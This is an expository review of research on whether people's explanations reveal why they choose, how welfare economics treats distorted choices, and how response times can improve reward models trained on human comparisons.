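Some people praised a feature found only in the photograph they were holding, which cannot have caused their choice. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally picked, such as by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn, so they still remembered something about their real choice.

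Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference on any of these measures between explanations of real choices and swapped ones. Looking for vague or hesitant explanations would therefore do little to help an analyst identify and discard invented reasons.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran the task on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials. People looked at the supposedly chosen picture for five seconds before explaining their choice, while an eye tracker recorded their pupils. At the end, the experimenters revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped trials.

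| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps mentioned at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unmentioned swaps that people later picked out | 83% | 29% |
| Other trials that people wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

With photographs, most of the silent participants noticed the changes. Thirty of the 41 mentioned them when asked, before they learned of the trick, whether anything about the experiment had been special. Nine of the ten who never spoke up during the task said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

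The evidence that people notice swaps without saying so is weaker for faces, which Johansson and colleagues used. It rests largely on pupil size, which increased after swaps whether or not people mentioned the swap. A wider pupil is a sign of surprise or arousal, but it does not show that the person could have said what was wrong. The computer task also had more swaps, and people more readily suspect a computer error than a photograph changing in someone's hand.

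The dispute matters more for whether people know their own minds than for whether an analyst can trust their explanations. Eight of the ten silent participants said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. The reasons do not describe what led to the choice, whether the person was fooled or just being polite.

Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to mention a swap when they had been more confident in their choice. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links confident but invented explanations to decisions that rest on weak internal evidence. This is a problem for studying distortions because defaults and order should mainly affect choices that people find close, where their explanations may be less reliable.

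### How well people know their own weights

In the studies above, researchers mostly asked about influences that people had little reason to notice. But someone who weighs a rental home's size against the traffic outside may well know how much each counted. Researchers can check by asking people how much weight they gave each factor and comparing their answers with the weights that best explain their choices.

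Earlier research on whether people can accurately report how they make choices gave mixed results. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the models used. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. But people often take shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature or counting which option wins on more of them. If an analyst fits a weighted sum to the choices of someone who used a shortcut, an honest report can look mistaken.

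Morris and colleagues therefore allowed for several shortcuts, and only 40% of their participants used the full formula. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes, or two films, described by nine features in a table. They then rated how much each feature had mattered and said which shortcuts they had used. The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accurately guessing that participant's weights and shortcuts.

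| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have produced the right method 17% of the time. About half of the people choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three had predicted 0.80.

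Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. These reports meet that standard, even though the observers saw all of the choices instead of just a brief description. People might still have relied on private knowledge of their own tastes, such as knowing they had always hated small homes, without any insight into the choices they had just made. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

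None of this contradicts the experiment with the stockings. Morris and colleagues laid out the features in a table, told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, and didn't let them answer for the first seven seconds. They also shuffled the order of the features and of the two options. A tendency to choose the option on the left would have added noise to people's choices, and nobody asked them about it. So people can know how much size mattered to them without knowing that position also did. Morris and colleagues suggest testing subtle visual cues in the future.

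The ratings are also too coarse to reveal a modest distortion in one person. Sellers in the lottery-ticket experiment described earlier gave the ticket about 24% more weight than buyers did, which would be a difference of 0.12 on a weight of 0.5. The stated weights for homes differed from the fitted ones by about as much, 0.12 to 0.13 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured weights differently, but it suggests that an analyst would need to average many people's ratings to detect a bias of this size.

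Stated and fitted weights can also agree when both are distorted, because fitted weights reflect any distortion that changed the weights the person used. If a prominent display made someone care more about kitchens for an afternoon, they might accurately report giving kitchens more weight. Their report would then match their choices, but neither would show what they care about on other days.

### Coding think-aloud reports at scale

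Think-aloud studies used to have only a few participants, because someone had to transcribe and interpret every recording. Wurgaft and colleagues automated both tasks. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the arithmetic steps the person had tried. A program checked each map and sent any with mistakes back for correction.

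This produced maps for 4,947 attempts by 541 people. Coding them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, took less than two hours and cost $74. The human coders needed more than eight hours for 50 attempts, and at that speed would have needed 816 hours for all of them. Each of the seven language models the researchers tried agreed with the human coders less than the two coders agreed with each other. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap.

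The software reminded people to speak whenever they fell silent, but the researchers still had to discard 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the puzzle.

Unlike final answers, the maps show which approaches people appear to have missed. Among people who failed a puzzle that required division, 47% never tried dividing, as far as the recordings show. This resembles a shopper never seeing the best item on a list, except that these people overlooked an idea. But some of them may have considered division without saying so, the kind of omission Duncker warned about.

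Arithmetic is also easy to code because a computer can check whether 7 times 3 makes 21, but there is no similar check for whether "this one feels safer" means that the speaker dislikes risk. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences instead of puzzles, using data from 72 people who each made 19 choices between gambles and explained their thinking aloud before choosing.

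Xie and colleagues gave a language model some of a person's choices and asked it to write a short program that would predict them. The model then tried to improve on its best program so far. In one condition it received only the choices, and in the other it also received what the person had said. The researchers scored each program on ten choices withheld from the model, ran the whole process ten times per person, and kept the best result.

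The program written with the think-aloud text fitted the ten choices better for 43 of 72 people (59.7%). If the text made no difference, a majority this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The evidence for an average improvement was much stronger (p = 0.001), so some people's programs must have improved a good deal. The scores probably overstate how well the programs would predict new choices, because the same ten choices guided the search and the final selection. This applies to programs written with and without the text, and does not obviously favour the text.

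The researchers then sorted the programs into three families. Some transform and combine the amounts and probabilities within each gamble before comparing the results. Others calculate a utility for each gamble and work directly with the difference. The rest apply rules, such as treating a gamble differently if it meets some condition. For 69.4% of people, adding the text changed which family the best program belonged to, often from the second to the first.

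Xie and colleagues conclude that the text reveals mechanisms that choices alone cannot. But a second search on the same choices may also end in a different family. If each search picked one of the three families at random, two searches would disagree for 67% of people, which is close to the 69.4% observed. The real search is surely less erratic, but the paper doesn't report how often two runs on choices alone disagree, so readers can't tell how much of the shift comes from the text. The researchers ran every search ten times, so this comparison should be easy to make.

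A change of family may also matter less than it seems. The logistic formula gives the same choice probabilities whether a program subtracts one utility from the other first or carries both through to the final step. Two programs from different families could therefore predict the same choices and imply the same preferences. The text would then be the only evidence for one over the other, and the choice between them would depend on whether the language model had understood it correctly.

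An explanation can predict people's choices well without describing how they made them. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a language model to reason in words before predicting what share of people would choose each of two gambles. They rewarded it for accurate predictions and a tidy format. It learned to write sensible accounts of human psychology, and when the researchers replaced the human choices with simulated ones based on expected value, its accounts changed to match. The model had no access to anyone's thoughts but, like the outsiders in the study of the job applicant, could produce a fitting explanation from general knowledge.

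### When a report can count against a distortion

A verbal report can count against an account of a distortion only if people would be less likely to give that report if the account were true than if it were false. In the 70/30 default example, the default-taker model implies that 40 of every 70 people (57%) who choose A when it is the default are default-takers, who never considered the options.

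Suppose people who weigh the options compare them aloud 90% of the time, and default-takers do so 10% of the time. If we hear such a comparison from someone who then chooses A, the chance that they are a default-taker falls from 57% to 13%. Now suppose we ask for an explanation after the choice. Nearly everyone can think of something to say, so perhaps 90% of those who weighed the options and 80% of default-takers will offer a comparison. Hearing one then lowers the chance only from 57% to 54%.

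We can also use these figures to test the whole model. The default-taker model predicts that about 44% of the people who think aloud and choose A will voice comparisons. If instead everyone weighs the options and the default gives A a uniform push, the figure should be 90%. For explanations given afterwards, the predictions would be 84% and 90%, and a small error in the assumed rates could erase the difference.

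These rates are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

Researchers can test whether people explain their choices accurately by setting up decisions whose cause they know. Johansson and colleagues did this by secretly swapping the photograph a participant had chosen for the one they had rejected, then asking them to explain the choice. In their experiment, true and false explanations were about equally detailed and certain, so neither quality is a good reason to believe someone's account of what caused a choice.

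The default also has to affect choices as it usually does while people think aloud. Suppose that 70% of a silent group choose A when it is the default, but only 55% of the people who think aloud do. Talking has then probably made some people who would have accepted the default consider the options, so their reports describe decisions they would not have made in silence. Researchers could detect this with a silent comparison group, like the one in the puzzle experiment.

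Some accounts of a distortion imply very little about what people will say. People may never notice a response bias, for example. They could compare A and B aloud at length and still have started out closer to choosing A. Such a report counts against the idea that they ignored the options, but not against a response bias. If the default instead makes A look better because people take it as a recommendation, some of them should mention this, perhaps by saying that the employer must have had a reason for choosing it.

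When a person says that the default made no difference, we learn almost nothing about whether it did, because shoppers denied that position had influenced them when it clearly had influenced some of them. An unprompted "I'll just leave it as it is" is much more informative, because someone who had compared the options and preferred the default would have little reason to say it.

Whoever codes the reports should not know which option was the default or which one the person chose. Otherwise they may read the choice into an ambiguous remark, and the report will seem to confirm what the choice suggested. Wurgaft and colleagues gave their language model each person's submitted answer along with the transcript. This is reasonable when the aim is to reconstruct the steps of a calculation, but a test for distortion would have to leave the choice out.

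## When evidence about the process justifies discounting a choice

Suppose a recording shows that an employee said "I'll just leave it" and took the default pension plan without reading about the other one. An analyst would know how the employee chose, but not whether the plan is good for the employee, who may have trusted the employer to pick well or may not have cared. To judge whether it is, the analyst needs a principle for deciding which choices are evidence of what is good for someone. Economists disagree about that principle, and some think it should not rely on evidence about the process at all.

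### Setting suspect choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to overrule as few choices as possible. They do not assume that people have true preferences hidden behind their behaviour. They say a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the frame. If an employee takes A when A is the default and B when B is, neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that the choices give no guidance between the two. They prove that under weak conditions these rankings never form a cycle.

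One way to separate frames from features of the options is to imagine that a planner makes the decision instead. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so its colour is a feature of the option. Default status is part of the frame, because "the plan I get if I do nothing" has no meaning once the planner is choosing.

Non-choice data can help us decide which choice to trust when a person's choices conflict. Suppose someone picks x after hearing both options described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If we then learn that the room was dark, we would trust the choice of x. We would do the same if an eye doctor certified that the person was blind, or if a brain scan showed damage to the circuits that process vision. In each case, the person misunderstood the options when choosing y. Bernheim and Rangel propose deleting such choices before looking for unambiguous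 ones. They define a mistake as a choice that was made under suspect conditions and is contradicted by the person's choices under sound conditions.

In their work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that repeated drug use damages the system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that it malfunctions when the user meets cues associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made near those cues and follow choices made elsewhere, such as a commitment in advance to stay away. But Gul and Pesendorfer, two economists who oppose this use of neuroscience, treat temptation as part of a person's preferences. In their 2001 model, a diner who craves a hamburger at noon may pick a vegetarian restaurant in the morning to avoid the craving. Even if a brain scan showed that a cue sets off a craving, people would still disagree about whether the craving is an error.

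Deleting choices can produce new rankings, but it cannot reverse a ranking on which all of the person's choices agree. This makes the proposal cautious but hard to apply to noisy choices. Under the drift-diffusion model, even someone with a drift of 2 toward A picks B about 2% of the time. Taken literally, a rule that ranks A above B only if the person never picks B over A would then leave every pair of options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel consider ranking options by what a person ordinarily chooses and ignoring the exceptions, but they see conceptual problems with that too.

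### Modelling the distortion instead

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that people have underlying preferences and that something distorts them. The analyst specifies a *distortion function*, which lists, for each possible true ranking, all the rankings that a person with those preferences might display. A ranking is a candidate for the person's true ranking if it could have produced everything the person did.

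In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person always sees options a, b and c in alphabetical order. Their choices follow the ranking c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays. Bernheim and Rangel's method would leave a and c unranked. Rubinstein and Salant instead suppose that the person takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one available if none is. On Monday the person passed over a and took c, so a was not good enough and c was. The person must therefore prefer c to a, and took a on Friday only because their standard was lower that day.

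Rubinstein and Salant work from choices and self-reports, but process data could test their explanation. If it is right, the person should stop on Friday after looking at a, without examining c. A log of mouse movements could show whether that happens. If the person studied all three options before taking a, the explanation would be wrong and could not support the conclusion that c is better.

A model of mistakes can imply that someone prefers one option to another even when all their reports rank the two the other way. Suppose someone ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another, placing b above a both times. Rubinstein and Salant assume that anyone who reverses two options that are far apart in their true ranking also reverses every pair between them. If the true ranking were c, b, a, d, the second report would violate this assumption, because it reverses c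 and d but leaves b above a. Only two true rankings fit both reports (c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c), and a is above b in both.

That result is worrying because it depends entirely on the assumption about mistakes. Rubinstein and Salant regard such assumptions as unavoidable, and point out that without them the unambiguous ranking gets less informative as data accumulate, since each new frame may add conflicting choices. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also favour modelling the decision process when a policy maker observes inconsistent choices, though they acknowledge problems with doing so. Bernheim still resists this approach, arguing that inferring well-being from choices raises serious conceptual difficulties, as does measuring it directly.

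According to Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, applied researchers increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

How much we can infer from a choice depends on how precisely the model specifies the distortion. Rubinstein and Salant describe a shopper who multiplies each product's utility by the number of advertisements seen for it. If the shopper picks *a* after seeing three advertisements for *a* and one for *b*, then *a* is worth more than a third of *b*. If the shopper picks *b* after seeing two for *a* and one for *b*, then *b* is worth more than twice *a*, so *b* is better. We can infer this because the model fixes the size of the distortion. In another of their examples, a website highlights some products, which can only help them, but by an unknown amount. Choosing a highlighted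 product over a plain one then reveals nothing. If being the default works like highlighting, we learn nothing about A and B from an employee who always takes the default.

### The objection that such data do not belong in economics

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay that had circulated since about 2005, Gul and Pesendorfer reject any use of process evidence to discount choices. They argue that if a theory based on non-choice evidence predicts new choices, economists can test it on choices and forget the evidence that inspired it, and that otherwise the theory adds nothing. They do not treat welfare as a separate question. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes their view that "welfare is defined to be synonymous with choice behavior". On this view, anyone who says that an employee chose badly is engaged in social activism.

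In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replies that critics of process data have defined economics to exclude such data without showing that the data are useless. He also thinks that relying on choices alone wastes effort. In bargaining experiments, people make more generous opening offers than theory predicts for selfish players who look ahead. They may fail to look ahead, or they may look ahead and care about the other player. A long series of experiments could separate these explanations by varying the game, but recording whether people look at the later rounds is quicker.

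Camerer's best counterexample concerns *ambiguity aversion*, the dislike of gambles with unknown odds. Gul and Pesendorfer had written that nobody had inferred a feature of people's preferences from a brain scan. Camerer and colleagues found that people with less ambiguity aversion had less activity in a region called the orbitofrontal cortex. They extended the pattern to patients with no activity there and predicted a value of 0.85 on their measure; the patients' later choices gave 0.82. The prediction is impressive, but it is about choices, so Gul and Pesendorfer could accept that the theory behind it had passed their kind of test.

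The default example shows where Gul and Pesendorfer's argument holds and where it doesn't. A shifted starting point and a changed drift lead to different choices if people take more care, so choices could eventually separate the two explanations, and response times only separate them sooner. But if two analysts agree on the drift under each default and disagree about which drift reflects what people want, no future choice will settle their disagreement. Gul and Pesendorfer would call it empty, yet the employer still has to pick a default, and the two analysts would recommend different ones.

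Defining welfare as choice also requires a value judgement. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that doing so is as much a matter of opinion as using reported happiness. Schipper adds that economists already rely on non-choice evidence when they decide whose welfare counts. Someone could build a machine that makes the same choices as any given person from a finite set of options, but few economists would say that the machine is better off for getting what it picked.

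Camerer says he has little to contribute on welfare itself. He recommends listing defensible cases of mistakes, preferably ones that the person's other choices confirm. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's position, and it leaves open what to do when two of a person's choices conflict and neither looks like a mistake.

### Which default shows the person's own view

Suppose response times show a drift of +0.42 toward A when A is the default and −0.42 when B is, with a central starting point in both cases. The distortion then lies in how people weigh the options. Let d be the drift that people would have without it, and let a and b be the pushes from the two defaults. Then

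d + a = 0.42

d − b = −0.42

As with choices alone, two equations cannot determine three unknowns, so the response times leave d open.

An analyst could add a group with no default. If its drift were 0.1, setting d to 0.1 would assume that people without a default choose without distortion. But they may be influenced by something else, such as which plan is listed first.

If we assume that both defaults influence choices equally, d = 0. This assumption is natural when nothing distinguishes the defaults, but employees may see them differently because of the employer's reputation. If they think that the employer made A the default for their benefit and B the default to save money, they have more reason to follow A than B.

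A default that people rightly take as advice gives them information. Bernheim and Rangel treat a person's information as part of what the person is choosing from. So an employee who follows good advice to choose A in one case and B in another has faced two different decisions and made no mistake in either. Response times cannot show whether the advice was good.

The default may also change how the choice feels. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) studies cases in which choosing itself affects welfare through guilt, pride or anxiety, and measures welfare by combining choices with people's reports of their well-being. If turning down the employer's plan makes someone feel disloyal, both drifts may accurately reflect how good the options are for that person, including their feelings. An adviser would then have to decide whether to count a feeling that the employer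 could remove by changing the form.

Some critics doubt that d exists. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues against the idea that each person contains a rational chooser whose preferences are distorted by psychology before they become choices. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* adds that such hidden preferences appear in psychological explanations without explaining anything. In the equations above, for example, the drifts of +0.42 and −0.42 already predict every choice and response time under the two defaults, and splitting them into d, a and b predicts nothing more. An analyst could answer that d represents what the person would choose under good conditions, but would then have to say which conditions are good.

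### Discounting fast choices

Speed is the easiest sign of bad choice conditions to record, and a quick choice can look thoughtless. Camerer notes that economists have used response times to infer how deeply people think about strategy. Researchers could easily extend this by treating slow choices as considered and ignoring the rest.

In the example, this would change nothing, because fast and slow choices split the same way under each default. Slowing people down would make matters worse. If they required twice as much evidence, the gap between the frames would grow from 40 percentage points to 68 (84% against 16%), because their choices would follow the distorted drift more closely.

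Ignoring fast choices helps when the default shifts the starting point, because that shift affects the quickest responses most. An analyst would therefore have to know what kind of distortion was present before applying this rule.

The rule can also do harm when there is no distortion at all, because people with strong preferences choose fast. Suppose that half of a group strongly prefers A, with a drift of 2, and the other half mildly prefers B, with a drift of 0.5 toward it. All of them start from the centre with boundaries at +1 and −1. Dropping the faster choices gives these results:

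| Choices the analyst keeps | Share of all choices | Share that go to A | Share made by people who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| Slower than 0.5 time units | 51% | 52% | 35% |
| Slower than 1 time unit | 20% | 40% | 18% |

The strictest version removes most of the people who care most, which turns a clear majority for A into a clear majority for B, even though nobody in the group changed their mind or behaved carelessly. Konovalov and Krajbich's data on repeated choices are also evidence against treating speed as a fault, since the choices people later reversed were slower on average than the ones they repeated.

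Speed is better evidence when it shows that something else went wrong. An employee who picks between two plans in less time than anyone needs to read their names cannot have compared them. Camerer suggests that confused people may take unusually long or answer too rapidly, and that eye tracking could show whether they looked at the instructions. In such cases, the choice should be discounted because the person lacked information, and the response time only helps to establish that.

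### Discounting choices made without the relevant information

This reason has wide support. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) proposes that regulators presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives only if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. The information condition is easier to apply, because to check for bias in the default example, a regulator would already need to know which default distorts the choice.

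American visitors to London often step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel say these visitors have missed something pertinent, since their other choices show that they want to avoid being hit. Gul and Pesendorfer say instead that the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming is unavailable to them. Camerer finds this strained, since nothing prevents the visitors from turning their heads. He compares the error to mistakes in naming the colour of the ink when the printed word names a different colour. In both cases people have to override a habit, and they improve with practice and do worse when tired or distracted. These facts suggest remedies, such as keeping a phone in one's pocket, that we would not find by calling the strategy unavailable.

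The example is persuasive because nobody doubts that an oncoming car is relevant. When someone choosing a pension plan skips the page on fees, a gaze record cannot show whether they were careless or the fees do not matter to them. An analyst could test the person's knowledge afterwards, as Bernheim and Rangel suggest. Someone who guesses that the fee is 0.2% when it is 2% has missed something that would matter to most savers. Telling the person the true fee and seeing whether the choice changes would be an even better test.

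Looking only at employees who read about the plans can mislead, because they may differ from those who didn't. Suppose 70% of employees prefer A. Those who would prefer the default have little reason to read, so only 30% of them do, while 80% of those who would prefer the other plan read about both. Readers choose the plan they prefer, and everyone else takes the default.

| | A is the default | B is the default |
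|---|---|---|
| Share of all employees choosing A | 76% | 56% |
| Share of readers choosing A | 47% | 86% |

Removing the uninformed choices widens the gap between the frames from 20 points to about 40 and reverses its direction. With A as the default, most readers choose B, although most employees prefer A. Each reader's choice is good evidence about that reader, but it is a mistake to treat readers as representative of the other employees.

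Bernheim and Rangel face this problem when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia. They propose replacing the deleted choices with those of similar people whose decisions are sound, for example people who make the same choices in the situations that are not suspect. In the table, readers and non-readers could match in age, pay and job and still differ in the one respect that matters. Inviting a random sample of non-readers to read about both plans for pay would give a better answer than any matching.

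In the original example, people may examine both plans equally well under both defaults. If the drift is still +0.42 under one default and −0.42 under the other, this rule gives no reason to discard either choice. It would favor one choice over the other only if the reading differed, for instance if people saw the fees of both plans when A was the default but not when B was. The choices made with A as the default would then be better informed, but they could still be distorted in some other way, so the analyst could not simply set d to 0.42.

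An informed choice may still not be good for the person who makes it. Sunstein argues that regulators may sometimes overrule even informed choices, because the ends people choose can make their lives go worse. Records of what people read would not help identify these cases.

### Discounting choices that people disown

A different approach is to show people that their choices conflict and ask which one they stand by. Bernheim and Rangel accept some evidence of this kind. An analyst may treat a choice as suspect if the person calls it a mistake because they overlooked or misunderstood a fact. A gaze record can support such a claim. For example, if someone says "I never saw the fee" and their eyes never reached it, the analyst has a checkable reason to set the choice aside.

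People may also disown a choice without pointing to any fact they missed. Bernheim and Rangel are sceptical of relying on such verdicts, because a choice between one's earlier choices is just another choice. Suppose someone plans on Monday to eat a salad on Tuesday, but then orders a burger. If we ask on Monday which choice should count, the person is as far from the meal as when planning the salad, so the answer cannot show whether distance improves judgement or makes people overlook how much they enjoy burgers. We could ask the person to choose which answer should count, and then ask the same about that choice, but there is no obvious place to stop.

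When an employee is asked to decide between their two conflicting choices, the way the question is presented can also affect the verdict. One choice has to be listed first, and an answer may have to be preset. A researcher could vary the order and the preset answer at random. If 60% settle on A regardless of the layout, the verdict at least does not depend on the layout. If 70% settle on A when A is preset and 30% do when B is, the verdict still depends on how the options are presented, which is the problem that asking people to reflect was meant to solve.

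People may revise their choices because they have reconsidered them, or because a researcher has just pointed out an inconsistency and they want to look sensible. Either motive would make their choices more consistent, so consistency alone is weak evidence that they have found what they want. Rubinstein and Salant's *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* describes choices that are perfectly consistent but the opposite of what the person prefers. In experiments on choice blindness, people justified choices they had never made, which suggests that a good explanation for a revision is also weak evidence that the person prefers the new choice.

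Chance can also produce revisions. Suppose each employee chooses A 70% of the time when A is the default and 30% when B is, independently each time. Someone who made conflicting choices and makes both again will pick the same plan twice 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If researchers invited people to reconcile their choices and 42% did so, the result would not be evidence that anyone had reflected. Researchers could measure this baseline with a second group that chooses again without hearing about the conflict.

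To find out how much of the remaining effect is pressure, researchers could tell people that many sensible employees keep both choices, make keeping them as easy as changing them, and ask for reasons before pointing out the conflict. If the revisions disappeared, people had probably been trying to please the researcher. If people still revised their choices and explained why with a fact that the gaze record shows they had missed, reflection would be the better explanation.

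Some people should not revise their choices. An employee who trusts the employer's advice may sensibly want plan A when the employer recommends A and plan B when it recommends B. Pressing that employee to choose the same plan in both cases would introduce a mistake, which the analyst would then record as the employee's considered view.

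## Response times in AI preference learning

Companies that train AI systems on human judgements, like the employer choosing a pension default, see people's choices but want to know their preferences. They typically show a rater two answers to the same request and record which one the rater chooses. A *reward model*, usually a large neural network, learns from many such comparisons to give each answer a score. The company then trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

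The reward model learns its scores through the Bradley–Terry formula. For each comparison, training tries to reduce a number called the *loss*:

loss = log(1 + e^−(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer is ahead by 2. In large data sets most pairs get only one verdict, which shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that training on a single verdict alone would push the gap between the two scores toward infinity. The gaps stay finite partly because the network tends to give similar answers similar scores.

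The strength of a preference matters when outcomes are uncertain. An AI system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well needs an estimate of how much better the good result is than the mediocre one. Response times could supply that information without extra work for the rater.

### From repeated questions to single comparisons

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early step in using response times for preference learning. In a *linear bandit*, a program repeatedly decides which question to ask next and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the options' known features. Li and colleagues added response times through the drift-diffusion model, using the ratio of average choice to average time described earlier.

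Response times help most when one option is clearly better. With a boundary of 1, people choose the better option 98.2% of the time if the drift is 2 and 99.8% if it is 3, a difference of fewer than two choices in 100. But the average time falls from 0.48 to 0.33, which is much easier to detect.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that Li and colleagues' guarantee for a question applies as the number of answers to it grows. Companies cannot ask each of several hundred thousand questions many times, and their reward models' scores are not simple weighted sums. Sawarni and colleagues therefore developed a method that works when each comparison occurs only once.

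With the boundary set to 1, the drift r for a pair equals its average choice divided by its average time. An obvious approach is to train one model to predict the average time m for each pair, and then to find the r that minimises

(z − r × m)²

where z is the choice, scored +1 or −1. The trouble is that any error in m goes straight into r. If the predicted time is 20% too short, the estimated drift will be 25% too large.

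Sawarni and colleagues correct for this with the actual response time t and a rough first estimate of the drift, r₀, from an ordinary reward model trained on choices alone. Their method minimises

(z − (t − m) × r₀ − r × m)²

For a single pair, the remaining error in r equals the error in m times the error in r₀, divided by m. Suppose the true drift is 0.5 and the true average time is 0.92. If m is 20% too low and r₀ is 20% too high, r is 0.475, only 5% too low. If either m or r₀ is exactly right, r is too. Statisticians call a loss with this kind of protection *Neyman-orthogonal*.

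In the first stage, an analyst fits r₀ to the choices, then either trains a second model to predict response times or calculates them from r₀ with the drift-diffusion formula. In the second stage, the analyst trains the final reward model on the corrected loss, ideally with data that the first stage did not use. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when utility is a weighted sum of features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, while the error of their method grows only polynomially.

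In tests by Sawarni and colleagues, the corrected loss beat both the naive version and the usual choice-only loss. One test used Pick-a-Pic, a data set of about 500,000 images that AI systems generated from text. But even in this test, the researchers simulated every choice and response time with the drift-diffusion model that their method assumes. The tests therefore don't show whether the method, which is robust to errors in predicting times, is also robust when people decide in some other way.

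### Averaging over raters who disagree

Sawarni and colleagues also assume that all raters share one reward function. In practice, raters' preferences differ, and companies often pool their answers without recording who gave each one.

Suppose that 80% of raters mildly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B. Everyone has a boundary of 1.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 80% | 20% |
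| Drift | 0.5 toward A | 3 toward B |
| Share choosing A | 73% | 0.2% |
| Average time | 0.92 | 0.33 |

A wins 58.5% of the choices, but the average drift is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices would find a drift of 0.17 toward A, and more data would only make the analyst more confident in that estimate. Dividing the average choice by the average time also gives the wrong sign, 0.21 toward A, because the ratio is valid only for people with the same drift.

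Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by giving each choice a weight that depends on its response time. They derive the only smooth weighting for which the average of choice times weight equals the average drift, however the drifts vary between people. With a boundary of 1, the weights are:

| Response time | Weight of the choice |
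|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the example, the minority's choices have an average weight of 3.0 and the majority's 1.1, which changes the result from A to B. The method works even if each rater answers only one question. To train a reward model, the analyst treats each weighted choice as a noisy measurement of the drift and fits an ordinary regression on the features of the two answers.

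B is the right answer only if the aim is to maximise average utility. A would win a majority vote, and response times cannot settle whether a company should maximise average utility or follow the majority. Economists have long objected to averaging utilities, arguing that nobody can compare one person's strength of preference with another's. Echenique and colleagues make the comparison possible by assuming that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious.

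They do not need to know the boundary in advance, because they can estimate it from how rare very quick responses are. Over a very short time, noise moves the evidence much more than drift does, so this rarity depends mainly on the distance to the boundary. But if raters differ in caution, the estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the group as the sample grows. If that boundary is 0.5, for example, a more cautious rater's choice at time 1 would count for almost nothing, instead of 0.16.

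Echenique and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as people who worked on the same type of task. If the boundaries are close together, the error is small.

As in the earlier comparison of two people, equal caution also has to include equal noise. A rater with half the noise and half the boundary of another rater would appear to care twice as much, even if both had the same drift.

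If every response time includes the same delay for reading, the original boundary estimate grows without limit. Echenique and colleagues correct the estimate for this case, but leave reading times that vary between people for future work. For long AI answers, they suggest adding a feature to the drift. This seems unlikely to be enough, because a term in the drift pushes people toward one answer, whereas having to read two long answers should slow the choice of either one.

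They tested the method on choices between money now and money later that Amasino and colleagues collected. They fitted a model to each person's choices and averaged the results across 98 people. Then they removed the names and tried to recover this average from a pooled sample of up to 5,000 choices. They measured success by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. The method reached about 0.998, while a Bradley–Terry model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

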